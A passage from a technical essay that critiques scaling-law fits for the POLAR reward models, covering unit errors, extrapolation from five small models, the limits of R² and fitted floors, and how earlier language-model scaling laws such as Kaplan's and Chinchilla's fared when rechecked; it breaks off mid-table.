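Under the first law, the loss falls from 0.424 to 0.373, or 12%, over the twentyfold range of model sizes. If the models are calibrated and uniformly confident, this corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 85% to 87.7%.

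That accuracy measures how well the models recognize sources, not how well they predict human preferences. Dou and colleagues don't say which training stage their "validation loss" comes from, but the amount of data rules out the stage that used the 150,000 ranked examples. If the 54 billion tokens had come from those examples, each one would have to be 360,000 tokens long.

The abstract in the conference proceedings describes the result much more loosely, as "a clear power-law relationship between computation and performance" with linear correlation coefficients approaching 0.99. The figures near 0.99 are values of R², and the correlation coefficients would be about −0.994 and −0.996. This error is harmless, since it slightly understates the fit, but the word "performance" could mislead. Most readers of a paper on reward models will take it to mean agreement with human preferences or success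 in training policies, and Dou and colleagues fitted no law to either. Their slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), correctly describe the relationship as one between validation loss and model size or compute.

### Preference accuracy in the released models

InternLM released two POLAR models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and they are the only ones with published preference accuracy. Both are larger than any model in the scaling experiment. The main test is the RMB benchmark, which has 3,162 questions with ranked responses. Dou and colleagues added a second set of real user queries. The best response to each question serves as the reference, and the reward model has to pick the better of the next two.

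Dou and colleagues also trained simpler versions of both models on the same human rankings. One version skips the first stage. The other skips it and also does without reference answers, which makes it an ordinary reward model. These versions show where the accuracy comes from:

| Version | 1.8B | 7B | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3% | 70.8% | 3.8 points |
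| With reference answers | 72.6% | 76.5% | 2.0 points |
| With reference answers and first stage (POLAR) | 74.0% | 76.3% | 1.2 points |

Reference answers raise accuracy by 9.3 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger one. The first stage raises the smaller model's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers the larger model's by 0.2. With about 3,000 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so the first stage's effect is not clearly distinguishable from zero for either model.

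This matters more for the scaling claim than the quality of the fit does. The power law describes how fast the model improves at the first stage. If training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.6 trillion tokens at that stage does not change its preference accuracy, then a lower loss on the same task is weak evidence of higher preference accuracy. The two could still be related in smaller models or on harder tests, but Dou and colleagues did not measure preference accuracy for the five models in the fit.

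Even the 2.3-point gap between the two POLAR models depends on how one averages the test's 12 categories. The overall figures apparently give more weight to the larger categories. With equal weights, both models average 74.8%. The larger model is ahead in five categories, behind in four and level in three. Its biggest gains are in chat (4.0 points) and harmlessness (3.5), and its biggest loss is in instruction following (7.7).

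Some categories have very few questions. The reward models' scores in science and mathematics (STEM) all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 84, which suggests that they were tested on 84 questions. If so, the smaller model's 79.8% and the larger model's 81.0% differ by one question. The reward models' reasoning scores appear to be out of only 13 questions.

The abstract's most striking comparison also comes from STEM, where accuracy rises from 54.8% for the best earlier reward model to 81.0% for POLAR-7B. Among the simpler versions, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model also scores 54.8%. Adding reference answers raises that to 77.4%, and the first stage adds the last 3.6 points, or three questions.

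The earlier reward models could not benefit from references in the same way because they had not been trained with them. Dou and colleagues tested these models with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result. Adding the reference lowered Skywork-Reward-27B's average accuracy from 72.4% to 70.6%. This was a reasonable attempt at a fair comparison, but POLAR still has information that the other models can't use.

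None of this makes the trend in the loss doubtful. It fell smoothly over a twentyfold range of model sizes, and there is a plausible reason why it should. The task has exact labels and a practically unlimited supply of examples. Telling two language models apart may also require noticing differences in knowledge, reasoning and tone, which matter to people too. Some of this clearly does carry over. With no human rankings at all, the 1.8-billion-parameter model agreed with human preferences 66.3% of the time, well above chance. (Ranking responses by their similarity to the reference, with a commercial text-embedding model from OpenAI, gave 65.5%.)

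The finished models also perform well for their size. POLAR-1.8B scored higher on average than Skywork-Reward-27B, with a fifteenth of the parameters, and POLAR-7B scored 5.8 points higher than the 72-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues had trained on forum votes and then on other preference data. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their two models score similarly on preference tests, but argue that such tests are too coarse. As evidence, they cite the policies trained with each model, which differed more with model size and the use of the first stage.

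### Two laws, two losses

Anyone using the laws needs to know the units of $N$ and $C$. $N$ is the number of parameters, although the axis of the plot against model size counts them in billions. For a model with a billion parameters, $N = 10^9$ gives a loss of 0.373, in line with the plotted losses of about 0.36 to 0.42, while $N = 1$ gives 0.9, which is worse than guessing.

The compute axis is labeled "Flop/s-days", but this is almost certainly a mistake, and the axis counts plain operations. One Flop/s-day is one operation per second for a day, or 86,400 operations. By the usual estimate of $6ND$, training a billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens takes $3.2\times10^{20}$ operations, which is only $3.7\times10^{15}$ Flop/s-days. The axis starts at about $10^{18}$, so if the label were right, the largest run would be far off the left edge of the plot. The fitted formula would also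 give that run a loss of 0.70, again worse than guessing.

With these corrections, both laws should give about the same loss for the largest run. They don't. The following figures are this report's own arithmetic, not results from the study:

| | Largest fitted run | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 54 billion | 0.94 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Compute, $6ND$ | $3.2\times10^{20}$ | $1.0\times10^{22}$ | $1.5\times10^{23}$ |
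| Loss from the size law | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Loss from the compute law | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The gap of 0.10 in the first column is twice the entire improvement that the size law gives between 50 million and 1 billion parameters. Rounding cannot explain it, since a constant of 0.9 could stand for anything from 0.85 to 0.95, which changes the loss by only about 0.02 either way. A different way of counting compute is no more likely to explain it, because the largest run would need over 1,000 times the $6ND$ estimate for the compute law to give 0.37. If the billion-parameter model trained on fewer than 54 billion tokens, the gap is even wider.

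The disagreement is also odd because the compute law is supposed to describe the best loss at each compute budget. No model in the experiment should have a loss far below that, but the size law predicts one for the largest model.

Other losses from the same project are closer to the compute law. Dou and colleagues ran separate trials to choose learning rates, using models of 116, 233 and 390 million parameters, among others. The size law predicts losses of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39 for these three models, but their losses in the trials were about 0.44 or higher, even though some runs used 104 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the scaling experiment.

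The study doesn't explain the mismatch. The two fits may have used different validation sets, or the size law may have used final losses, after the learning rate had been lowered, while the compute law used losses from the middle of training. Either would shift one line relative to the other but leave both straight. The exponents are probably more trustworthy than the constants, and it would be unwise to use either formula to predict an absolute loss.

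### From one billion parameters to seven

The largest model in the fit has a billion parameters. POLAR-7B has 7 times as many and trained on about 67 times as many tokens, so it used roughly 470 times the compute. Neither released model appears on the scaling-law plots. The laws therefore describe five small models and haven't been tested on the larger ones.

POLAR-7B also differs from the fitted runs in its ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was about 510, compared with at most 54 for the billion-parameter model. The compute law describes models that make the best use of each compute budget, so a model with a very different ratio could deviate from it even if the law holds.

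Extrapolation entered the project in a second way, through the training settings. A learning rate that suits a small model may not suit a large one, and trial runs with 7 billion parameters are expensive. Dou and colleagues therefore fitted laws for the settings as well. They trained models with 100 to 924 million parameters at learning rates between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, drew a smooth curve through the losses for each configuration, and took the rate at its lowest point. Then they did the same for the batch size, which is the number of examples in each update, trying values from 128 to 1,024. The results were

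$$\text{learning rate} = 0.0002306\; N^{0.01125}\, D_p^{-0.66587}\, D_{rm}^{0.33916}$$

$$\text{batch size} = 31.9032\; N^{0.06944}\, D_{rm}^{0.52997}$$

where $D_p$ is the amount of text on which the underlying language model originally trained and $D_{rm}$ is the amount of data in POLAR's first stage.

According to the first formula, model size hardly affects the learning rate. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raises it by 2%, whereas Stiennon and colleagues settled on a much lower rate for their larger model. The amounts of data matter much more. A language model with ten times as much original training should get about a fifth of the learning rate, presumably because large updates would destroy more of what it had learned.

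Dou and colleagues trained POLAR-7B with a learning rate of $1.67\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 4,343, more than four times the largest batch they had tried. The language model behind POLAR-7B had originally been trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 18 times the maximum of 220 billion for the models in the learning-rate trials.

These formulas also have a problem with units. Dou and colleagues state that $N$, $D_p$ and $D_{rm}$ in the learning-rate formula are all in millions. In those units, the formula gives POLAR-1.8B a learning rate of about $1.5\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the reported $1.4\times10^{-5}$, so anyone who used it as printed would train far too slowly. With parameters in millions and tokens in billions, both formulas reproduce the reported settings of both models to within about 5%.

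Another discrepancy is harder to explain as a misprint. The learning-rate trials all used a batch size of 256, and in the batch-size trials Dou and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch. Under that rule, POLAR-7B should have had a learning rate 17 times as high as the formula gives, but the rate they report is the formula's value without the increase. They may have had good reasons to be cautious in a run that occupied 912 processors for a week, but the final run did not follow the procedure used in the trials.

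If the settings were poor, POLAR-7B would have ended with a higher loss than a well-tuned model of its size, and comparing its final loss with the scaling laws' prediction could reveal this. Dou and colleagues plot the loss of both released models throughout the first stage and describe a steady decline, but they don't compare the final losses with the 0.34 or 0.39 that the laws predict. InternLM has released both models as they were before they were trained on human rankings, so the comparison needs only the validation data from the original experiment and no new training.

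## What a correlation near one can show with few points

The size law that Dou and colleagues fitted to five reward models has an R² of 0.9886, which makes the correlation about −0.994. With a correlation that strong, five points leave little doubt that the loss falls as models grow. They are weak evidence that it falls as a power law, since many other smooth curves would fit about as well, and they are hardly any evidence that it will keep falling the same way in larger models.

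The same law, $L = 0.9N^{-0.0425}$ for sizes from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, can serve as a worked example. This example assumes five models evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, each 2.11 times as large as the last (50, 106, 224, 473 and 1,000 million parameters). Dou and colleagues gave no intervals, so the ones below are calculated from this spacing, the published R² and the textbook formulas for straight-line fits.

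### Chance and the trend

If size had no effect on the loss, five models could still line up by luck. The usual test of this converts the correlation into

$$t = \frac{|r|\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of points. For $r = -0.994$ and five points, $t$ is 16.1, and chance alone would produce a value that large about once in 2,000 tries. (Even without any correlation, five losses in random order would run from highest to lowest only once in 120 tries.)

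Run backwards, the formula gives the smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 5% level. It depends heavily on the number of points, as does the precision of the exponent, which the last column gives for a fixed R² of 0.9886:

| Scale points | Smallest significant correlation | 95% uncertainty in the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | ±136% |
| 4 | 0.950 | ±33% |
| 5 | 0.878 | ±20% |
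| 10 | 0.632 | ±9% |

With two points, the correlation is always 1 or −1. With three, even 0.994 would not be significant. With five, it easily is, so the trend in POLAR's loss is real, at least on the data where Dou and colleagues measured it. But the test rejects only the idea that size has no effect.

The correlation is itself an uncertain estimate. Fisher's method for putting an interval around it first stretches the scale near 1:

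$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+|r|}{1-|r|} = 2.93, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = 0.71$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for $z$ of 1.54 to 4.31, which converts back to correlations from about 0.91 to 0.9996. This is only a rough guide, because the method treats the sizes as random draws when the researchers chose them. Still, if two studies of five models each find correlations of 0.95 and 0.994, those results don't show that one trend is more regular than the other.

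The correlation also depends on the range of model sizes. If POLAR's five models spanned a fourfold range instead of a twentyfold one, with the same exponent and the same scatter around the line, the correlation would drop from 0.994 to about 0.974.

### How precisely five points fix the exponent

The exponent is more useful than the correlation, because it sets the gain from a larger model. Its standard error follows from R² and the number of points alone, whatever the spacing of the sizes:

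$$\text{SE}(\alpha) = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2(n-2)}} = 0.0425\sqrt{\frac{0.0114}{0.9886 \times 3}} = 0.0026$$

With three degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 3.182 standard errors, or 0.0084, either way, so the exponent lies between about 0.034 and 0.051. Doubling the model's size therefore cuts the loss by between 2.3% and 3.5%. The difference compounds over many doublings. Halving the loss would take a model about 800,000 times larger at the upper end of the interval and 670 million times larger at the lower end.

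A forecast for a single new model needs two more quantities. One is the scatter of the points around the line, $s$, which is the standard error of the exponent times $\sqrt{S_{xx}}$, where $S_{xx}$ is the sum of squared distances of the log sizes from their mean. For the assumed spacing $S_{xx}$ is 5.61, so $s$ is 0.0062, or about 0.6% of the loss. The other is the distance from the middle of the data. A model with 7 billion parameters is 31 times as large as the middle one, and ln 31.3 is 3.44. The 95% prediction interval for the log of its loss is then

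$$\pm\,3.182 \times 0.0062 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{3.44^2}{5.61}} = \pm\,0.036,$$

or about 3.6% either way. The law predicts a loss of 0.343 at 7 billion parameters, so the interval runs from 0.331 to 0.356. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters should lower the loss by 7.9% according to the law, but anything from about 4.5% to 11% would be compatible with the five points.

At 70 billion parameters, 70 times the size of the largest model in the fit, the interval widens to 5.3% either side of a predicted loss of 0.311. This apparent precision depends on the true relation staying a straight line up to that size, an assumption the formula provides no way to test.

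### The same five points with a floor

Correlation is a weak test of whether a relationship is linear. If a quantity falls by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units over four equal steps, its decline is accelerating, yet its correlation with the step number is −0.973.

A more realistic reason for scaling curves to bend is that the loss has a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an error in the fitted floor can distort the exponent, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor out of the fit can easily lead to exponents less than half their correct value.

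To see what this would do to the example, put the floor at 0.30 and draw a curve through the two end points of the published law, with losses of 0.4237 and 0.3730. Above the floor, the loss falls from 0.1237 to 0.0730 while the size grows twentyfold, so the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.1237/0.0730)}{\ln 20} = 0.176.$$

This is four times the published exponent, although the two curves are almost the same within the range of the experiment:

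| Parameters | Power law without a floor | Power law with a floor of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.4237 | 0.4237 |
| 106 million | 0.4104 | 0.4084 |
| 224 million | 0.3975 | 0.3950 |
| 473 million | 0.3851 | 0.3833 |
| 1 billion | 0.3730 | 0.3730 |
| 7 billion | 0.343 | 0.352 |
| 70 billion | 0.311 | 0.335 |

If the first five losses in the last column are treated as data, a straight line fitted to them on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.0425, the same as the published one, and an R² of 0.9965. This is a better fit than the one Dou and colleagues report, even though the points, by construction, do not follow the fitted law. Only the residuals show the mistake. The points lie about 0.3% above the line at both ends and 0.1% to 0.3% below it at the three sizes between. Real scatter of 0.6% would hide this pattern.

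The two curves diverge outside the range. The gap in loss looks small, and for a calibrated and uniformly confident model it amounts to only about one point of accuracy at 70 billion parameters. But the gap in the model size needed to reach a given loss is enormous. If the loss floor is 0.30, a model needs 19 billion parameters to reach the loss of 0.343 that the published law predicts at 7 billion, and about 38 trillion to reach the 0.311 that it predicts at 70 billion.

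There is nothing special about 0.30. The following curves all pass through the same two end points, and the third column gives the R² of a straight line through five noise-free points from each:

| Curve | Exponent | R² of the straight line | Loss at 7 billion | Loss at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same absolute fall with every doubling | none | 0.9996 | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| Power law, no floor | 0.0425 | 1.0000 | 0.343 | 0.311 |
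| Power law, floor 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.9996 | 0.346 | 0.320 |
| Power law, floor 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.9965 | 0.352 | 0.335 |
| Power law, floor 0.33 | 0.260 | 0.9909 | 0.356 | 0.344 |

Every R² in the table is higher than 0.9886, even though the bottom row has a model with 70 billion parameters doing no better than the published law predicts for one with 7 billion. The curves are hard to tell apart because the loss falls by only 12% from the smallest model to the largest, and over a range that narrow any gently bending curve is close to a straight line.

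The prediction interval covers scatter around a straight line, but not the possibility that the line is the wrong shape. At 70 billion parameters it runs from 0.295 to 0.328, and the forecasts with floors of 0.30 and 0.33 both lie above it. At 7 billion parameters both forecasts fall within the interval, though the one with a floor of 0.33 only just does. Checking POLAR-7B's final loss could therefore show that the size law fails badly, but a loss of 0.352 would not show whether there is a floor.

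It would be hard to settle the question by measuring more precisely at the original sizes. A standard test for curvature compares the end points with the middle ones. With a floor of 0.30, the scatter would have to shrink from 0.6% to about 0.14% for that test to have a fair chance of detecting the bend.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) argue in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that observations can be consistent with a power law, and can sometimes rule out a particular rival, but can rarely if ever make the power law certain. They study a different kind of power law, which describes how often earthquakes or cities of various sizes occur. Their statistical tests do not carry over to a handful of training losses, but the general principle does.

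*On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares a power law plus a floor with an exponential decay plus a floor, which has the same number of parameters. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for curves plotted against data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for curves plotted against model size. This is good evidence against exponential decay, but it doesn't help choose between the rows of the table above, which are much closer to one another than to an exponential.

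### When the floor becomes a free parameter

The obvious remedy is to estimate the floor $L_\infty$ along with β and α. This removes a bad assumption, but it reveals how weakly the data constrain the parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined how different two fits can be when both match the data almost equally well.

Their clearest demonstration uses invented data. They generated ten losses from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, over compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ operations, and added 2% noise. They then fitted a power law with a floor twice, from different starting guesses. The two fits differed by less than 0.12% in fitting loss (the measure of mismatch that the procedure minimizes). When the fits were extended to 300 times the largest budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor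 of 74.6.

Two fits might be a fluke of the starting guesses, so Mlodozeniec and Frei also wrote an algorithm that bounds the forecasts of all good fits. It divides the space of possible parameter values into boxes. They rewrote the formula so that a larger value of any parameter can only raise the predicted loss, so two opposite corners of a box bound every prediction inside it. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the rest into smaller ones. At 300 times the training range, fits within 1% of the best possible fitting loss predicted losses from 0.120 to 0.239.

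The formula that generated the data gives a true loss of about 0.045 at that scale, well below the band. All the fits assume a single exponent and a floor, but the real curve has two exponents and no floor. Even a band that includes every near-equal fit covers only one family of curves. If that family is wrong, the true loss can fall outside the band, just as the losses with a floor fell outside the interval for a straight line.

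Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous, and said so. They also fitted the usual five-parameter law to four real sets of language-model runs, with 81 to 149 runs in each. The parameters are a floor, and a coefficient and exponent each for model size and data. For each set, they looked for other fits that matched the runs at least as well as the one a standard search returned. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss.

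Part of that spread comes from poor searching rather than from the data. The standard search had stopped at fits between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible, which made it easy for other fits to match them. (One of the four sets is the data behind DeepMind's Chinchilla law, whose original fit fared badly when others rechecked it.) But Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search to look for the extreme fits, so the true spread could be wider than they found, but not narrower.

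A 300-fold extrapolation is not unusual for reward models, since the step in compute from the largest fitted POLAR run to POLAR-7B is even larger. Those four sets also had at least 81 runs each, rather than five. The POLAR size law is free of this kind of ambiguity only because its formula fixes the floor at zero, which is also largely why its interval is narrow.

### Points that share their errors

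The formulas so far also assume that the errors in the points are independent. Five separately trained models come reasonably close to meeting this assumption. The fit against compute meets it less well, because it uses losses from the middle of training, so a single run can supply many points.

Successive checkpoints of one run share their starting weights, data order and validation set, so if the run starts badly, all of its early points are likely to be high. Plotting the loss every hundred steps instead of every thousand gives ten times as many points and a smoother curve, but tells us very little more about how another run would turn out. If neighbouring measurements have errors with a correlation ρ that fades steadily with distance, a standard approximation is that $n$ of them give as much information about an average as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. With ρ at 0.95, 100 checkpoints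 are equivalent to two or three independent measurements. Any interval for POLAR's compute exponent should therefore treat the five runs, not the checkpoints, as the units of evidence.

Selection can also make a curve look more regular. A compute law usually describes a frontier, the lowest loss that any run reached within a given budget, so the curve can never rise as the budget grows. Suppose compute made no difference and every run's loss were a random draw from the same normal distribution. The lowest loss so far would still fall as more runs were added. On average, it would be 0.56 standard deviations below the mean after two runs, 1.03 after four, 1.42 after eight, 1.77 after sixteen and 2.07 after thirty-two. These averages have a correlation of −0.996 with the logarithm of the number of runs.

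In a real sweep most of the improvement is genuine, and with only five POLAR models there is little to select from. The effect matters more in sweeps with dozens of runs, particularly if some budgets have more runs to choose from than others. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, a study of models that match images with text, also fits its curves to the frontier, but it tests them on larger runs not used in the fit, which is a sound way to check whether the selection harmed the fit.

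Researchers can also select the range of a fit. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, measured exponents for small networks of different widths and depths. When several networks were about the same size, they kept only those among the best. The largest networks departed from the power law, so they had to decide where it stopped. To avoid choosing by eye, they fitted a circle to the first three points, then the first four, and so on, and kept the set whose circle had the largest radius, because a short arc of a very large circle is nearly straight.

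This is a reasonable way to estimate the slope of the straight part. Quoting the R² of the selected points as evidence that the relation is straight would be circular, because the procedure picked them for lying close to a line. The stopping point may also be the most interesting part of the data, since with noisy data the points that depart from the line could be the first sign of the floor.

Most sweeps train one model per size, so the scatter around the line is the only estimate of how much results vary between random seeds. With five points, that estimate is poor. For POLAR, it is 0.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.35% to 2.3%. The four sets of language-model runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei used are far larger, but each loss still comes from a single run, and they note that their analysis ignores this randomness. Repeating the smallest size with different seeds would give a better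 estimate for little extra compute. For the same number of training tokens, five runs of a 50-million-parameter model take a quarter as much compute as one run of a billion-parameter model.

### Formulas with too much freedom

A curve with as many parameters as points can usually pass through all of them, whatever the truth. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closer to this than is comfortable. They did not train a reward model. They used reinforcement learning to teach a language model with 14 billion parameters to reason before predicting the next token of a text, and measured how often it was right. For the scaling analysis, they fitted

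$$P(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + P^*,$$

where $P$ is the accuracy, $C$ is the training compute and $P^*$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches in the long run. The fit has three free parameters and six points, the accuracies after 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 training steps. They offer high values of R² as evidence that the curves capture the trend.

Nearly every problem described above applies to this fit. All six points are checkpoints of one model. At step 500, Dong and colleagues switched to a method that selects training examples dynamically, so the first three points and the last three come from slightly different processes. The validation set has 200 samples, although each presumably supplies many tokens to predict. The analysis covers three levels of difficulty, but the levels are defined by minimum thresholds, so the hardest tokens apparently count in all three, and the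 good fits at each level are not independent confirmations.

The accuracy did rise with training, and the curves describe that rise well enough. But six such points cannot establish $P^*$, the one parameter that would indicate how far the method can go. Dong and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they list establishing scaling laws for their method as future work.

Researchers can gain the same kind of freedom by trying several formulas and keeping the best. One defence is to decide in advance which forms to compare and to charge each for its parameters. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) did this with seven points per curve and four candidate forms. It used the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, and more so when points are few. For $k$ parameters and $n$ points, the penalty is

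$$2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

With seven points, the AICc penalty is 7 for a straight line and 14 for a power law with a floor, so the power law scores better only if it cuts the squared error by a factor of about 2.7 or more. With five points, the penalties are 10 and 30, and the squared error has to shrink by a factor of about 55. A form with four parameters can't be scored on five points because the denominator in the penalty is zero.

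So with five POLAR-sized models, the criterion would almost always select the straight line, whether or not a floor exists. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into noise, but the result should not be reported as evidence that there is no floor.

When the materials study fitted its curve against model size alone, the best fit included a floor, even though the training data came from physics calculations and should contain no irreducible noise. A joint fit to model size and amount of data didn't need a floor. The curve had apparently flattened because the larger models ran short of data, rather than because they had reached a true floor. A reward model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs could flatten in the same way, and more labels would then improve it again.

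Trying several test sets has a similar effect to trying several formulas. If loss had no relation to scale on any of 12 independent benchmarks, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one showed a significant trend at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their forum-vote experiment by showing the curves for all 12 of their tests, including those that stayed flat or rose.

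### Error from the test set

Preference accuracy also has sampling error because it is measured on a limited number of pairs. For an accuracy $A$ on $m$ independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/m}$. At 80% accuracy and 1,000 pairs, this is 1.26 points, so the 95% interval is about 2.5 points either way. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 25,000 pairs.

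These errors are large compared with the effects that sweeps try to measure. Suppose five models are spaced like POLAR's, and accuracy really rises by 1.8 points per doubling, as Stiennon and colleagues reported for summaries. Neighbouring models then differ by about 1.9 points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the typical correlation would be about 0.94 even though the true trend is perfectly straight, and a much higher correlation would be due to luck.

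In practice, researchers test all their models on the same pairs, which makes comparisons more precise. Only the pairs on which two models disagree affect the difference between their scores. If one model scores 80% and another 82% on the same 1,000 pairs, and they disagree on 100 of them, the 2-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points. With separate test sets of the same size, the margin would be about 3.4 points.

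However, sharing a test set also hides part of the error. If the 1,000 pairs happen to be unusually easy, every model scores too high by a similar amount. The points still lie close to a line, so neither the correlation nor the residuals show that the whole line is too high. The same is true of a loss measured on a shared validation set. Scatter around a scaling curve therefore understates the uncertainty about how the models would do on new pairs.

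### What to report instead of r

The most useful thing to publish is the size, training tokens, final loss and preference accuracy of every run, including runs that the fit left out. For POLAR's size law, five pairs of numbers would let anyone replace the assumed spacing in the example above with the real spacing and try other formulas. The exponent should come with an interval, computed by resampling whole runs if the points are checkpoints. A residual plot takes up little space and is a better test of shape than R². *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends one because patterned residuals can point to a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture or a problem with the training procedure.

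If several formulas fit about equally well, a paper should report their forecasts together. In the worked example, they give a loss between 0.30 and 0.34 at 70 billion parameters, depending on the floor. This range is less impressive than a correlation of 0.994, but it could help someone decide whether to train a model of that size.

Predicting runs that the fit has not seen is a stronger test than any of these. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes held-out points in every plot and ranks formulas by how well they predict such points. It measures this by root mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 0.05 is a miss of about 5%. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits each formula to runs below a compute threshold and scores it on the runs above. As the threshold rose and the fit included more points,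 the prediction errors shrank and the confidence intervals narrowed. The researchers used the errors on larger runs to choose between formulas, which they could not have done with a correlation on the fitted points.

A held-out run must be far enough from the fitted runs to test the predictions a developer will rely on. In the example of five losses with a floor of 0.30, a straight line fitted to the four smaller models predicts a loss of 0.370 for the largest. The true value is 0.373, an error of 0.8%, which is barely more than the scatter, so a researcher could reasonably report that the law had passed. That test extrapolates by a factor of only 2.1, and the same straight-line assumption is off by about 2.4% at 7 billion parameters and 7% at 70 billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks that a law predict held-out runs "at the scale where decisions will actually be made". A held-out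 model with 1 billion parameters is not close to that scale for a developer choosing between reward models of 7 and 70 billion.

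## How scaling fits have fared when rechecked or extrapolated

Reward models have too short a history to show how often a law like POLAR's holds at larger scale. There is a longer record for ordinary language models, whose developers have used scaling laws to plan expensive training runs since 2020. Other researchers have redone the fits, repeated the experiments and compared forecasts with finished models. The results are mixed, and the failures have had little to do with scatter around the fitted line.

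### How to split a compute budget

The best-known failure is a fit for how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent close to 0.5, which means that both should grow about 3.2-fold.

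Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer by training a full-size model, Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens, and it performed better.

Other researchers used more than 900 training runs to trace the disagreement to three causes. Kaplan and colleagues hadn't counted the computation in the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models. They had raised the learning rate to its full value over the same number of steps in every run, which was too slow for small models. They also hadn't tuned the optimizer separately at each scale. The effect of each error changes steadily with model size, so the errors can change the slope of a fitted line without making it look less straight.

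In two of the fits from those 900 runs, the exponent was 0.571 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.59) without separate tuning at each scale and 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) with it. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the predicted optimal model size is 183 billion parameters under the first fit and 77 billion under the second. The intervals are narrow and don't overlap because each covers only the scatter among runs with one set of training choices, not the effect of changing those choices.

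In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of how performance depends on the amount of training data, Viering and Loog (2021) warn more generally that the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. A researcher who tunes once and keeps the settings fixed will therefore get a suboptimal curve. Wang and colleagues took a similar risk when they used one learning rate for all three sizes of reward model.

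### An interval fifty times too narrow

Chinchilla's own law needed correcting as well. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

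Here $E$ is the floor, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. The best model size then grows as compute to the power $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found this suspiciously precise. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a published plot in which the colour of each dot encodes its loss. They set aside five runs with very little text per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the formula to the other 240. They estimated $a$ at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, around 50 times the published width. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require around 600,000 training runs.

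The cause was that the fitting software stopped too early. Such software adjusts the coefficients step by step until further steps seem to achieve little. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made each step's improvement look small. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs. Each of those fits also stopped close to where it had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

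A blog post, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted the data for their recheck. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted data from the same plot with a more precise method and got an interval about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50, so their conclusion stands. It also found another way to produce the tiny interval: if every bootstrap fit starts from the finished fit rather than from scratch, a common shortcut, the estimates again hardly change. An interval computed this way for a reward model would be just as misleading.

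Early stopping also shifted the coefficients themselves. Working out a few values from both sets shows where they disagree:

| | Original coefficients | Refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
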